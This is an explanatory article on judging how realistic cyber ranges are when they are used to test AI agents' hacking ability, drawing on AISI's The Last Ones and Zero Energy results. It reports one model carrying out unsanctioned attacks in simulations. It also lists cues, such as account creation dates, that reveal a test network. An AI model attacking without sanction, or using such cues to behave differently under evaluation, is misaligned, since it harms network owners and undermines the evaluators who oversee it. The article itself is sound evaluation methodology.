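# How red-team operators judge whether a simulated network is realistic enough to test AI agents

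## What a cyber range is and what "realistic" can mean

A cyber range is a simulated computer network where people practise attack and defence, or test security tools, without touching real systems. NIST's *Cyber Ranges*, a fact sheet from the US standards agency, describes a copy of an organisation's local network, with its tools and applications, connected to a simulated internet that carries traffic and can include web pages and email. A range may use real hardware or combine it with virtual machines, which are computers that run as software on another computer.

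Training people is probably the largest use of cyber ranges. Garg, Boualouache and colleagues note in *A Survey of Cyber Range Training Exercise Scenario Description, Generation, and Execution* that experts were already asking for such advanced test environments in 2009, and that early work simulated attacks in laboratory networks to study worms, programs that copy themselves from machine to machine. Nato now holds a large exercise on a range every year. The Irish Times' *‘There is real pressure’* (2026) reports that in the latest one, some 1,800 soldiers and civilians from 34 countries spent seven days defending digital versions of their own countries, including power grids, against a team of Nato hackers.

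More recently, laboratories and government institutes have begun to test AI agents on ranges. An AI agent is a language model that runs tools and chooses its own next steps towards a goal. The testers want to know whether such an agent could break into a company, but few companies would let them try it on a live network, so they build an imitation. The more closely the imitation resembles a real network, the more they can learn from the test. People who attack real company networks for a living are well placed to judge that resemblance.

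### A company network with ten hosts

An invented engineering firm might have ten hosts (a host is one machine, physical or virtual, on a network). Four are laptops, for reception, finance, an engineer and the IT administrator. One is a web server that the public can reach. The other five are internal servers: a file server with the firm's designs, a database, a backup server, a server that collects security alerts, and a domain controller. Firewalls, which block connections the firm has not allowed, separate the web server from everything else and the laptops from the backups.

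The domain controller runs Active Directory, Microsoft's system for managing the accounts, machines and permissions of a company network. Active Directory groups accounts and machines into domains, and domains into forests. This firm has one domain in one forest, while a large company may have several of each, sometimes because it bought other companies and never merged their systems. Whoever controls the domain controller controls nearly everything in the domain.

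Suppose an intruder has taken over the receptionist's laptop and account through a fraudulent email. The intruder then begins reconnaissance, which means finding out what machines, accounts and services are on the network. Any ordinary Active Directory account can usually read much of this information, so the intruder learns the names of the other hosts, who the administrator is and where the shared folders are. Most of this is useless, but the intruder does not yet know which parts are useful.

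Privilege escalation means gaining more rights than the starting account or machine provides. The receptionist can use the laptop but cannot change its security settings. If the administrator left a password in an old installation file, the intruder who finds it gains full control of the laptop.

Lateral movement is going from one compromised machine to others. If the administrator used that same password on all four laptops, the intruder can move to the engineer's laptop and from there reach the designs on the file server.

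Both weaknesses in this story are misconfigurations rather than software bugs, meaning settings, permissions or password practices that weaken security even when every program is up to date. The chain from the reception desk to the designs is an attack path. Although it can be drawn as a line, the intruder alternates between the three activities, because each new account gives access to things the last one could not reach. The intruder then has to look around again, sometimes without finding anything useful.

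### What a red-team operator does

A red-team operator is a professional whom an organisation hires to attack its live network as a real intruder would. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's authority on the subject, also calls this practice adversary simulation. NCSC's *Adversary simulation* defines it as a test of an organisation's ability to prevent, detect and respond to attacks. QinetiQ, a British contractor that sells such exercises, says a penetration test locates vulnerabilities, while a red team demonstrates what an attacker could do with them and how well the defence holds up. That description is sales copy, but it agrees with the NCSC's definition. At the ten-host firm, the most valuable finding might be that the alert server recorded the intrusion and nobody looked at the record for three days.

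A capture-the-flag task is a hacking puzzle in which a player finds a hidden string, the flag, usually on one or a few machines. The player knows that somebody hid the flag, that a solution exists, and that most of what is on the machines was put there for a reason. An operator knows none of this about a client's network. The player also doesn't normally have to avoid detection, whereas an operator who sets off an alarm early may only be able to test how fast the client reacts.

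"Red teaming" has a second meaning in AI, where it covers almost any attempt to make a model misbehave. For that reason, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, dropped the term for some of its work. When an expert tries to get a model to complete a hard task, AISI calls it "task-based probing".

### How AI testing moved from puzzles to networks

AISI is the best-documented example of the change. Mahmoud Ghanem (2025) described it in a February talk, *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI*. When his team designed its first tests in 2023, most evaluations of AI models in this field consisted of written questions with graded answers. AISI often had access to a new model for only a short time before release, so it went straight to capture-the-flag tasks, which a program can mark by comparing the agent's answer with a hidden string.

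AISI first commissioned its own tasks and later adapted public ones. Competitors publish their solutions to public tasks, so a model may have read the answers. But hundreds of people may have tried the same task, and their results give testers a free human baseline, the measured performance of people on the same test. For its custom tasks, AISI had to recruit people and collect that baseline itself.

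Marking by string comparison also gives an agent that did nine-tenths of the work the same score as one that did nothing. Testers therefore divide tasks into checkpoints, or have people or programs read the logs to see where the agent got stuck. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Vízner and colleagues, 2026) describes a test with checkpoints. Each agent had a machine running Kali Linux, a version of the Linux operating system that comes with security tools, connected over a private network to one target. The best model tested completed 35% of the checkpoints on average, and agents did worst on tasks that required unusual discovery or adapting over a long stretch.

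Checkpoints make the score finer, but they don't make the target more like a company's network. Ghanem had several complaints about the tasks' realism. They mostly ran on Linux servers, although corporate offices typically use Windows. They used a handful of containers at most, which are lightweight packages that each run a program in isolation on a shared operating system. Every container could reach every other, so the agent could map the whole network with one quick scan. There were few false leads, and hardly any task required much reconnaissance. Defensive monitoring was also rare, although Ghanem would probably first want to check whether an agent could avoid it. Success meant finding a string, whereas a real intruder has to get data out of the network or cause some other effect.

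He explains the missing reconnaissance by saying that searching a large network is "incredibly boring", and that people who design puzzles for players leave the boring parts out. Those parts may be among the most useful for measurement, since he expected people and models to differ there in ways worth knowing.

Ghanem attributed these faults largely to habit and to the tasks' origin in competitions, and thought none of them was inherent to capture-the-flag tasks. A designer could add a monitor, some decoy hosts or a Windows machine. This seems right, and it means that puzzles and ranges differ only by degree, since a puzzle with enough of these additions is a small range. AISI decided that building from scratch was a better use of its effort.

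### Why the existing ranges did not fit

Cyber ranges existed before 2025, but Ghanem said AISI did not borrow one because the available ones had been built for other users.

Some ranges were built for older kinds of AI. A reinforcement-learning agent learns by trial and error from a reward, over a very large number of rounds, so it needs a simple environment that resets quickly. Researchers built simulated "gyms" for such agents; *Dynamic Cyber Ranges* (2026) cites two, CybORG and CyGIL. Other ranges were built for automated attack programs that follow a set procedure. *ARENA* (2026) gives the example of Caldera, a tool from the US research organisation MITRE that runs multi-step attack campaigns, but only after a person has set up the target and typed in the addresses, credentials and file locations it needs. A range for Caldera can therefore have little of what a language-model agent has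 to discover unaided. Ghanem said that these ranges were overfitted to the AI of the past, and that language models run into difficulty in the places where range builders have to spend more to be realistic.

Other ranges, built for human trainees, were a better starting point in his view, but they often offered an artificially narrow choice of actions. An exercise that teaches one vulnerability works best when the student can do little except find it. Garg and colleagues' survey of 107 publications from 2010 to 2025 lends this some support. It describes instructors who write attack scenarios by hand and struggle to keep them current, and it still lists realism among the gaps in the field. A script with one intended attack path suits a class, but it is a weak test of whether an agent can find a path that nobody planned.

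There is also a shortage of people to build cyber ranges. Ghanem said the people who know how to build a convincing company network are busy defending real ones.

AISI's solution was to run virtual machines on its own physical servers. Virtual machines allow almost any operating system and any network layout. The team considered keeping containers and adding software that imitates firewalls between them, but it would still have had trouble with operating systems other than Linux and with realistic monitoring. The team also had doubts about programs that generate ranges automatically from a collection of weaknesses. These programs can shuffle the routes through a range, but they rarely produce a coherent story in which, say, a document on one machine reveals how another part of the network works, because that requires someone to think about the company as a whole.

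Other testers moved in the same direction. *Autonomous Adversary* (2026) criticizes Cybench, a well-known collection of capture-the-flag tasks, for leaving out multi-host networks, and therefore most lateral movement. It cites another benchmark, CAIBench, as evidence that success on isolated tasks does not reliably predict success at a whole attack. SiliconANGLE's *Hack The Box debuts HTB AI Range* (2025) reported that Hack The Box, a training company, had opened a range for testing agents alongside human operators. *AgentCyberRange* (2026) offers an open set of ranges on which an agent must find a way in from outside, establish a foothold, explore and then compromise several hosts. SpecterOps (2026), the US security company that designed and built ranges for AISI, advertises its environments as larger and more complex than those of capture-the-flag and AI evaluation providers. This claim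 comes from a sales brochure, though the brochure also includes an endorsement from AISI.

AISI moved from The Last Ones, a small and weakly defended company network, to Zero Energy, a hardened one. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that the builders deliberately planted no route to the goal in Zero Energy.

### Five things that can be realistic or not

A range can be realistic in one respect and crude in another, so it helps to separately assess its structure, content, everyday activity, opposition, and the starting position and goal.

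Structure covers how many hosts a network has, which operating systems they run, and how firewalls, domains and forests divide them. Ghanem's complaints about Linux and flat networks are about structure. A flat copy of the ten-host firm would be easier to attack than the original, since the intruder at reception could reach the backup server directly. The effect of leaving out the cloud is harder to judge, because it removes both a barrier and a route for the attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that AISI acknowledges most organisations now rely on cloud services to manage identities, and that a network entirely on the company's own premises is unusual.

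Content is what is on the hosts: programs and their versions, accounts, permissions, files, and the weaknesses among them. A planted path is an attack path that the builders put there on purpose. It guarantees that the test has a solution, a guarantee no real network offers, and this makes a range easier, at least for an agent that suspects a solution exists. Content can be realistic without a simulated company around it. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes FrontierCyber, a suite of 226 challenges that tests models on current off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted vulnerability. GPT-6 Astra solved 86 and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. These results help show whether a model can find flaws in real products, but they show much less about whether it can find its way around a company's network.

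Real networks are also full of clutter, such as forgotten accounts, abandoned projects and machines that nobody dares to switch off. Operators may call this clutter, along with the surrounding traffic and user activity, enterprise noise. In a clean range without it, an agent wastes less time on irrelevant material, but it also misses the useful things that clutter can contain, such as a password in an old installation file.

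Everyday activity is what people and programs do on the network while the test runs, such as logging in, opening mail and saving files. NIST's definition allows for simulated traffic and email, but AISI's ranges at the time of Ghanem's talk did not test whether an agent could exploit users once it was inside. The lack of users makes a range harder to attack than a real firm's network, because the agent has nobody to deceive and cannot use a session that a careless employee left open. It also makes the range easier to attack, because nobody notices a laptop behaving oddly and reports it to the administrator.

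Opposition is whatever tries to catch or stop the attacker. It includes endpoint protection (software on each machine that records, flags and sometimes blocks suspicious behaviour) and the security operations centre (the team that watches alerts and responds to intrusions). A range can have the software without the team. Of all the gaps between a range and a real network, missing opposition most clearly makes the range easier. AISI has said that its ranges were easier targets than real networks because they lacked active defenders, defensive tools and any penalty for actions that would raise an alert. The *AgentCyberRange* results suggest that such a penalty would have affected the agents. When there was a defence, agents in those tests set off honeypots (decoys meant only to expose intruders) and left warning signs.

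The starting position and the goal shape the rest of the exercise. AISI's ranges begin at the point of initial network access, so they skip the fraudulent email. Red teams call this assumed breach, where the test starts with the attacker already inside the network. Ghanem reasoned that intruders have many ways to get in, and he wanted to learn how far an agent gets afterwards. But agents that start inside can have very different levels of access. An agent on the receptionist's laptop, with her account, starts far better off than one that can reach the same laptop over the network but has no password. Builders can also give an agent the wrong level of access by accident. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that a setup error in Zero Energy gave the models more access than AISI had intended.

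The goal set for an agent can also make a range easier or harder than reality. A precise goal makes the task easier because the agent knows what to look for and when it has finished. But the range can become harder than reality if the goal is too narrow. A thief at the engineering firm needs only the designs and may get them without touching the domain controller, yet that theft would count as a failure in a test that requires full control of the domain.

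A sixth source of difference is the range artefact, a side effect of the technology used to build the range. It is a feature that exists only because the network is simulated and that changes how hard the test is. For example, AISI's virtual machines solved the problem of Windows, but in Zero Energy the institute switched off a Windows protection for stored credentials because it worked badly inside nested virtual machines, according to Help Net Security.

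A range is therefore not necessarily easier than a real network just because it leaves things out. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI’s Offensive Capabilities* reports the NCSC's remark that Zero Energy, despite its omissions, may have been more secure than many live company networks. This is compatible with AISI's statement that missing defenders make its ranges easier. Suppose a copy of the ten-host firm had nobody reading the alerts, but its administrator had deleted the old installation file and given every laptop its own password. An intruder who sets off alerts but knows many software flaws would do better in the copy than in the firm, while one who relies on other people's carelessness would do worse and might not get past the first machine.

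## Deciding what the test is meant to show

Whether a simulated network needs a security team depends on what the test is meant to show. If testers want to know whether an agent can keep track of a long attack, for instance by using in the tenth hour a password it found in the first, a network that nobody watches is good enough. If they want to tell a bank that an agent could rob it, the same network is nearly useless. Before looking at the network, a reviewer should therefore ask the testers what they hope to conclude.

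Ghanem said that AISI builds its ranges to model the risks of advanced AI, that is, to work out how it might do harm and how much. Test results can also serve as evidence in a safety case, which AISI defines as a structured argument that an AI system is safe in a particular setting. In 2024 AISI published a template for one part of a safety case, the "inability" argument, in which a developer tries to show that its model lacks offensive cyber capabilities.

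A range must be no easier than companies' networks to support a warning that an agent can break into them, and no harder to support a claim that it can't. The lack of defenders therefore makes a success weaker evidence and a failure stronger evidence. The lack of users can make either result more or less convincing. A failure is also weak evidence if the testers stopped the agent early, because AISI found that raising the cap on how much computing an agent may use changes its measured ability.

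### Three claims and the realism they need

Testers might want to show one of three things. The most modest is that the agent can carry out a long attack in which each step depends on earlier ones. A stronger claim is that it can take over a small, weakly defended network, and the strongest is that it can take over a typical defended company.

| Kind of realism | It can chain steps | It can take over a small, weakly defended network | It can take over a typical defended company |
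|---|---|---|---|
| Structure | Several hosts, some out of reach until the agent has taken others | The size and layout of a real small firm, usually with Windows and Active Directory | Many more hosts, several domains, cloud services |
| Content | Steps with no shortcut around them, and no published solution | The sorts of weakness that small firms really have, in similar numbers | Reasonably maintained systems, years of leftovers, no guaranteed path |
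| Everyday activity | Unnecessary | Useful, since staff leave things open and also notice things | Necessary |
| Opposition | Unnecessary | As little as such firms have | Endpoint protection and people who respond to alerts |
| Start and goal | Any, if the testers state them | A start that a real intruder could reach, and a goal that would hurt the firm | A start outside the network, or a claim that covers only intruders already inside |

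For the first claim, the company need not be believable, so a reviewer would look mainly for shortcuts. If a range artefact lets the agent jump from step 5 to step 20, reaching the end does not show that it can manage the steps in between.

Testers making the second claim can leave out a lot, because a weakly defended firm lacks those things too. But the network has to be weak in the ways such firms usually are. Builders who want a chain of 30 steps may have to plant more weaknesses than even a careless administrator would leave, and arrange them so that each leads neatly to the next. A long chain can also make the test harder than a real attack. The invented firm with ten hosts fell to one old installation file and one shared password, so an agent that can't finish a chain of 30 steps might still do very well against it.

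To support the third claim, a simulated network can leave out very little, and somebody has to know what companies' networks are usually like to call it "typical". Even Zero Energy, AISI's hardest range, falls short. Help Net Security notes that it lacked cloud services, a security operations centre, real users and legacy clutter. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, as saying that the Zero Energy results are not proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organisation, and that they provide no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team.

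### Taking the attack from real incidents

To support claims about real companies, a test needs some link between its range and real attacks. Irregular's *CyScenarioBench*, a working draft, describes one way to make that link. Irregular, the company behind FrontierCyber, starts with real incidents and extracts the attackers' decisions, their constraints and the characteristics of the victim's systems. It turns each incident into an attack tree, a diagram of the possible routes to a goal, and notes at each point what the attacker must be able to do and what the network must contain. It then builds a new network to fit the tree. Irregular keeps the scenarios private so that a model can't have read the solutions.

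The benchmark has three levels. A task tests one skill, a path follows one branch of the tree, and a campaign is a whole attack with several possible routes and much uncertainty. Results from tasks alone can't support even the modest claim about chaining. Irregular reports that models commonly do well on separate tasks, then fail when they have to order them or recover from their own mistakes. In its later test of GPT-6 Astra, Irregular reported an average benchmark success rate of 59%, against 27% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

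Irregular also tries to supply some of the everyday activity and opposition that most ranges lack. Its simulated employees are more or less wary depending on their role, and respond when the agent tries to deceive them. In some scenarios the agent has to pick login details out of a recorded meeting. Monitoring tools react to the agent's actions.

An operator could still doubt that a network modelled on a real incident is realistic. Incident records mostly describe how the attack worked and usually contain much less about the rest of the victim's network, including whatever the intruders looked at and ignored. The builders have to invent that part, which may be most of the network. They can also study only the incidents that somebody noticed. Irregular doesn't name the incidents in its description, and keeping the networks private so that models don't see the solutions also prevents outside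 operators from checking the resemblance. Irregular runs these networks in containers, which AISI decided against for its own ranges. Irregular also concedes that a simulation can't fully reproduce the defences and human behaviour of a live system, and that its measurements of how errors build up over a long attack are coarse.

### The Last Ones and Cooling Tower

The Last Ones is the best-known test of whether an agent can take over a small company network. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a network of about 20 hosts on four subnets, which are separate sections of a network. An agent must complete 32 steps, from first reconnaissance to control of the whole network. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours, but this is what the builders expected, not a measured human baseline.

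In April 2026 AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, which the AI company Anthropic had announced that month. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the range, in 3 of 10 runs, and that it completed 22 of the 32 steps on average. The next best model, Anthropic's earlier Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps and never finished. Each run had a budget of 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that a language model reads and writes. Mythos Preview's performance was still improving near that limit, and AISI expected it to do better with a larger budget.

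The runs were more uneven than the average suggests. Ten runs averaging 22 steps make 220 steps, and the three complete runs account for 96 of them. The other seven therefore stopped after about 18 steps on average, only a little beyond Opus 4.6. Roughly four-fifths of the newer model's lead came from the three complete runs. Perhaps some obstacle near the middle of the chain stops most runs, and an agent that gets past it can usually finish. A reviewer would want to know what that obstacle is, because if it requires one rare technique, the range partly measures that technique, and its 32 steps are a weaker test of endurance than they seem. AISI cautions that the number of steps completed does not show whether an agent stalled because it lacked hacking skill or because it could not sustain a long plan.

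A few weeks later AISI received a newer checkpoint (a later saved version) of Mythos Preview. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that this checkpoint finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 runs. According to AISI, Mythos Preview also solved the six longest tasks in AISI's collection of single, self-contained hacking problems on every attempt, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens. Each of those tasks would take an expert eight hours or more. On the range the model had forty times that budget and still failed in 4 of 10 runs. This is decent evidence that chaining steps across a network is a separate difficulty, though The Last Ones is also longer than any of those tasks.

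AISI's other early range, Cooling Tower, simulates an attack on an industrial control system, the kind of equipment that runs power plants and factories. It has 7 steps, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. The first Mythos Preview checkpoint did not complete it, but AISI warned against concluding that the model couldn't attack industrial equipment, because it had become stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range before reaching that equipment. The early failures were therefore evidence about the model's ability to attack office systems, even though the range's name suggests a test of industrial sabotage. The newer checkpoint completed Cooling Tower in 3 of 10 runs.

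From the April results, AISI concluded that Mythos Preview was at least capable of autonomously attacking "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" once somebody had gained access to the network. The phrase "at least" allows for the capped budget, "small" reflects the 20 hosts, "weakly defended" reflects the absence of anyone or anything to stop the agent, and "vulnerable" reflects the weaknesses the builders put there. AISI added that it could not say for sure whether the model could attack well-defended systems.

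AISI tested one small corporate network, The Last Ones, and drew a conclusion about a class of them. That generalization is reasonable only if the weaknesses in The Last Ones resemble those of real small companies. Judging whether they do takes someone who has seen many such companies from the inside, because more runs on the same range can't establish it.

### What ten runs can show

Three successes in ten runs also leave the success rate on The Last Ones itself very uncertain. A common way to express the uncertainty is a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate about 95 times in 100. The Wilson interval is a version that suits small numbers of trials. With an observed rate p, a number of runs n, and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, its two ends are

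(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.3 and n = 10, this becomes (0.492 ± 0.343) / 1.384, or about 11% to 60%. A model that nearly always fails on this cyber range and one that succeeds more often than not could both plausibly have produced the April result.

The interval for the newer checkpoint's 6 of 10 is about 31% to 83%, which overlaps heavily with the older checkpoint's. If the two were equally good, nine successes in twenty runs would split at least as unevenly as six to three about 37% of the time by chance. The increase from three to six is therefore weak evidence that the newer checkpoint was better, though it probably was, since it also solved Cooling Tower, which no model had done before.

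The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, reported that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 2 of 10 runs in AISI's first evaluation of the model. AISI's later post gave 3 of 10 and did not explain the change. AISI may have tested another version the second time, since a chart description in The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* refers to "GPT-5.5-Cyber". This is unconfirmed, and AISI may equally have repeated the runs or marked them differently. By the same arithmetic, two successes in ten give an interval of about 6% to 51%, so either figure supports the same conclusions.

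Thirty successes in a hundred runs would narrow the interval to about 22% to 40%. AISI estimates that a full run with Opus 4.6 costs roughly $85, so a hundred would cost about $8,500. A newer model may cost more, and AISI often has only a short time with a model before its release, which may limit the number of runs more than cost does.

How much precision the testers need also depends on the claim. One genuine success is enough to show that an agent can finish the range. To estimate the danger to a particular kind of company, testers need the success rate and the number of attempts an attacker would get. An agent that succeeds 30% of the time has about a 66% chance of succeeding at least once in three independent attempts. Across the interval around that 30%, the chance ranges from 29% to 94%. These figures assume that a failed attempt doesn't hurt the attacker's later chances, which is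 true on The Last Ones because nobody is monitoring the network. On a defended network, defenders might notice the first failure and shut the attacker out.

The interval also covers only this network, but people usually want to know how an agent would do on a different small network. AISI had only two ranges, so it left them out of its estimates of how fast cyber ability is growing. When it compared open models with closed ones, it treated the ranges as weaker evidence than its larger set of single tasks.

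### The starting position and the instructions

Agents on The Last Ones start with access to the network but, The Decoder reports, without any credentials. An operator would ask which real intruder starts there. Someone who tricked the receptionist by email would normally have her account too. The agent is more like a visitor who has plugged a laptop into a network socket in the meeting room. That visitor is better placed than an outsider but worse placed than most people who get in by email, so AISI's result covers neither case exactly. AISI's phrase about access already gained is accurate, but a reader could easily assume it includes a working account.

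Testers can measure how an agent's starting position affects its results by varying that position. Mathur reports that AISI intends to do this in the next version of Zero Energy, with one starting position outside the network and one inside. If an agent fails from outside but succeeds from inside, testers learn that getting in is the hard part, which they couldn't learn from a single starting position.

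What a test shows also depends on the agent's instructions. AISI said it explicitly directed Mythos Preview to carry out the attacks, so the results show what the model can do when told to attack. They are not evidence that it would attack a company unprompted. AISI studies that question separately. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models did.

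Instructions can also give away part of the solution. If testers tell an agent to take over the finance laptop, look for passwords there and try them on the file server, success shows only that it can carry out their plan. Help Net Security reports that the agents on Zero Energy received only the objective, so their success is better evidence that they can plan. A reviewer should therefore read the exact prompt as carefully as the network diagram.

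Testers may also have removed a model's usual restrictions. AISI disabled the cyber safeguards of the models it tested on Zero Energy, and noted that the results do not reflect how the models perform with those safeguards on. Disabling them is right for testing what a model is capable of, but not for testing what a criminal with an ordinary subscription could do.

That an agent can help an unskilled person carry out an attack is a further claim. Irregular designed CyScenarioBench partly with that in mind, and it distinguishes models that speed up capable attackers from models that enable people who could not otherwise attack. A run in which the agent works alone can suggest that such help is possible, but it can't show how much a beginner would gain, since a beginner might misunderstand the agent, interrupt it or give it a bad objective.

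### How others repeated the claim

Some headlines and subheadings about AISI's April results left out its qualifications. The Decoder mentioned weak defences in its headline, *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end*, but not in a subheading further down, where it wrote that the model "can autonomously hack corporate networks". The text of the article did go on to give AISI's caveats. Computing's headline, *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute*, has "unprecedented" in quotation marks, but the word does not appear in AISI's post, which called the model "a step up".

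The biggest overstatement came from the security consultancy Airbus Protect, whose blog (2026) described AISI's evaluation as the first to test Mythos rigorously against "real-world cyber capabilities". That stretches a result from one simulated network of 20 hosts into something close to the third claim. AISI wrote in May that its evidence did not show how such abilities would carry over to defended, real-world systems.

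Others played down the result. Quinn's *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?* described the model as powerful on isolated tasks but weaker on "complex, real‑world attack chains". The scores partly support this, since Mythos Preview solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles but finished The Last Ones only 30% of the time. However, no earlier model had finished it at all, and AISI had singled out multi-step attacks as the area of significant improvement. The attack chains in the test were also simulated. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Security Institute Advocates Security Best Practices After Mythos Test* reported that the model had succeeded in "only" three of ten attempts, but it quoted AISI's caveats almost in full, so readers could judge for themselves.

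Builders have reasons to describe their ranges generously. SpecterOps' *Introducing GhostWorks* (2026) calls The Last Ones, which the company helped to build, "a realistic enterprise cyber range". It may well be realistic and also small and weakly defended, as AISI describes it, but a customer who read only SpecterOps' description would probably picture a bigger and better defended network.

A description of one range can also end up applied to another. In December Mathur introduced Zero Energy as a simulation of an attack on a small, weakly defended company network with stronger security controls. AISI had used the first half of that description for The Last Ones, to contrast it with Zero Energy.

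## Checking reconnaissance: size, clutter and everyday activity

Once the testers have said what they hope to conclude, an operator can do reconnaissance from the first account, as an intruder would. The operator notes which machines, accounts and shared folders exist, which operating systems the machines run, and who is logged in at that moment. Active Directory also stores the date each account was created and roughly when its owner last logged in. This reconnaissance might take half an hour at the ten-host engineering firm, but it can take days at a large company.

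The operator judges whether the network looks like a company's and, more importantly, whether the differences change how hard the attack is. Implausible employee names make a simulated firm look unrealistic, but they don't make any attack easier. A firm with only eleven accounts, three of them with administrator rights, may look plausible, but an intruder has so few accounts to check that finding an administrator takes little work.

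### Signs of a laboratory

Builders make a range in weeks or months for one purpose, while a company's network grows over years to serve thousands. Most signs that a network is a laboratory come from that difference. Practitioners' accounts support some of the signs in the table, and the others are inferences from how builders are likely to work.

| Sign | How a range comes to have it | What it does for the attacker | Basis |
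|---|---|---|---|
| One quick scan shows every machine | The builders connected everything to everything | Supplies the whole map at the start | Ghanem, on capture-the-flag tasks |
| No old machines or leftovers | Every machine is a fresh copy of a few templates | Removes dead ends, and also forgotten passwords | Help Net Security, on Zero Energy |
| Nobody logs in | The firm has no employees | Removes people to exploit and people who might notice | Help Net Security, on Zero Energy |
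| Few accounts | The builders made only the ones that the attack needs | Makes every account worth a look | Inference |
| All accounts have the same creation date | A script made them | Exposes any account that a builder added later | Inference |
| Names hint at the solution | The builders named things for their own convenience | Points to the next step | Inference |
| Empty mailboxes and file shares | Nobody has ever worked there | Makes any file that does exist a likely clue | Inference |

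Creation dates can reveal which accounts were added for the attack path. Suppose a script creates 200 accounts for the engineering firm on a Monday, and on Tuesday a builder adds three more by hand because the attack path needs them. An agent that sorts the accounts by date finds those three at the end of the list, so the 200 ordinary accounts, which were meant to lengthen the search, make almost no difference.

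Names are harder to judge because real administrators also choose helpful ones. A range can fairly include a server called "backup01", even though the name reveals its purpose, because an intruder could find the same name on a live network. A name or description is a fault if it refers to the test, as with a folder called "stage 3" or an account whose description mentions the weakness it illustrates.

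No single sign proves much. A company that recently moved to a new directory may have thousands of accounts with the same creation date, and a new branch office has empty shares. But the company that moved will still have old files, old machines and the accounts of former employees, so an operator should consider the signs together.

An agent that recognises a laboratory may also keep trying where a real intruder would give up and find another victim.

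### How many machines

The Last Ones has about 20 hosts on four subnets, or about five per subnet. In *Comparing AI Agents to Cybersecurity Professionals in Real-World Penetration Testing*, Lin, Jones and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents and ten professionals on a university's live network, which had about 8,000 hosts on 12 subnets, or about 670 per subnet.

The range therefore resembles a large network much more in how it is divided into subnets than in how much each subnet contains. An intruder can examine every machine in a subnet of five, but in a subnet of 670 has to choose which to examine, and choosing well is a large part of an operator's skill. However, universities are unusual, and 20 hosts is a reasonable number for the small firms that AISI's conclusion covered.

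A lot of what is missing from a range is equipment that nobody sits at, though builders who want a bigger network may think first of adding laptops. For *PHASE*, Lamp, Hiser and colleagues (2025) had five experts sort the devices on a university network into those that people use directly and those that run by themselves. In the autumn term of 2024, they identified 103 desktops and laptops and 250 printers, thermostats, servers and other automatic devices. In the summer, when fewer people were on campus, the figures were 50 and 229.

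### Leftovers and live activity

Noise in an enterprise network is either static clutter, such as dormant accounts and irrelevant documents, or live activity, such as logins, scheduled jobs and traffic. The two affect an attack differently, and a range can have plenty of one and none of the other.

Idle clutter lengthens an intruder's search but can also reward it, since a retired server that is still switched on may have gone years without updates and a former employee's account may still have all its rights. Using a dormant account can help an intruder avoid notice, because the account has no regular user to report odd behavior. But if defenders are watching, a login from the account of someone who left two years ago is one of the easier things to spot. Clutter also makes decoys more believable. A server with no apparent purpose looks suspicious on a tidy network of ten hosts, but on a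 real network it is probably just another old server.

Everyday activity makes an attacker's opportunities come and go. A laptop is reachable until its owner takes it home, and an administrator's session exists only while the administrator is logged in. Employees can also notice the attacker. Ordinary traffic can hide an attacker's actions, though that matters only if somebody is monitoring the network.

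The timing of activity can therefore matter as much as whether it happens. Suppose the engineering firm's administrator logs in to the file server once a week, and an intruder who is present at that moment can use the session. According to Help Net Security, the median run on Zero Energy lasted 15.4 hours for GPT-6.2 Astra and 42.6 hours for GPT-6 Astra. If a run starts at a random moment, it has about a 9% chance of including the weekly login if it lasts 15.4 hours and about a 25% chance if it lasts 42.6 hours. An intruder who stays for a month will see about four logins.

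Builders can shorten the wait by having the administrator log in every hour, but then the agent gets in an afternoon what a real intruder might have to wait up to a week for, at some risk of discovery. They can instead keep the weekly schedule and let the agent run for a week. This is more realistic and also tests whether the agent thinks to wait, but it takes up a lot of the testers' time.

### The arithmetic of clutter

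A simple calculation shows how much still clutter can lengthen a search. Suppose an intruder examines N objects, such as accounts, files or machines, one at a time in random order, and k of them are useful. The k useful objects divide the N − k useless ones into k + 1 groups: one before the first useful object, one between each useful object and the next, and one after the last. Since the order is random, every group has the same expected size, (N − k)/(k + 1). The intruder has to get through the group that comes before the first useful object and then examine that object, so its expected position is

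(N − k)/(k + 1) + 1 = (N + 1)/(k + 1).

With 30 objects, 6 of them useful, the intruder finds the first useful one at about position 4 (31/7). With 3,000 objects and the same 6 useful ones, the first useful one is at about position 429 (3,001/7), so the search takes almost a hundred times as long.

This holds only if the number of useful objects stays the same. If the larger network also has a hundred times as many weaknesses, 600 of them, the intruder finds the first at about position 5. A big network is no harder to search than a small one if its builders scaled everything up together, because the difficulty depends on the proportion of useful objects. A reviewer can't learn that proportion from the number of hosts.

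Sellers of ranges tend to advertise size. SpecterOps' *Cyber Ranges for AI* promises "production-like" scale and scenarios that represent the "greatest hits" of the company's work for clients. Even if every weakness in those scenarios came from a real network, the proportion of objects useful to an attacker could easily be higher than in any single client's network, because the scenarios would leave out the many days consultants spent finding nothing.

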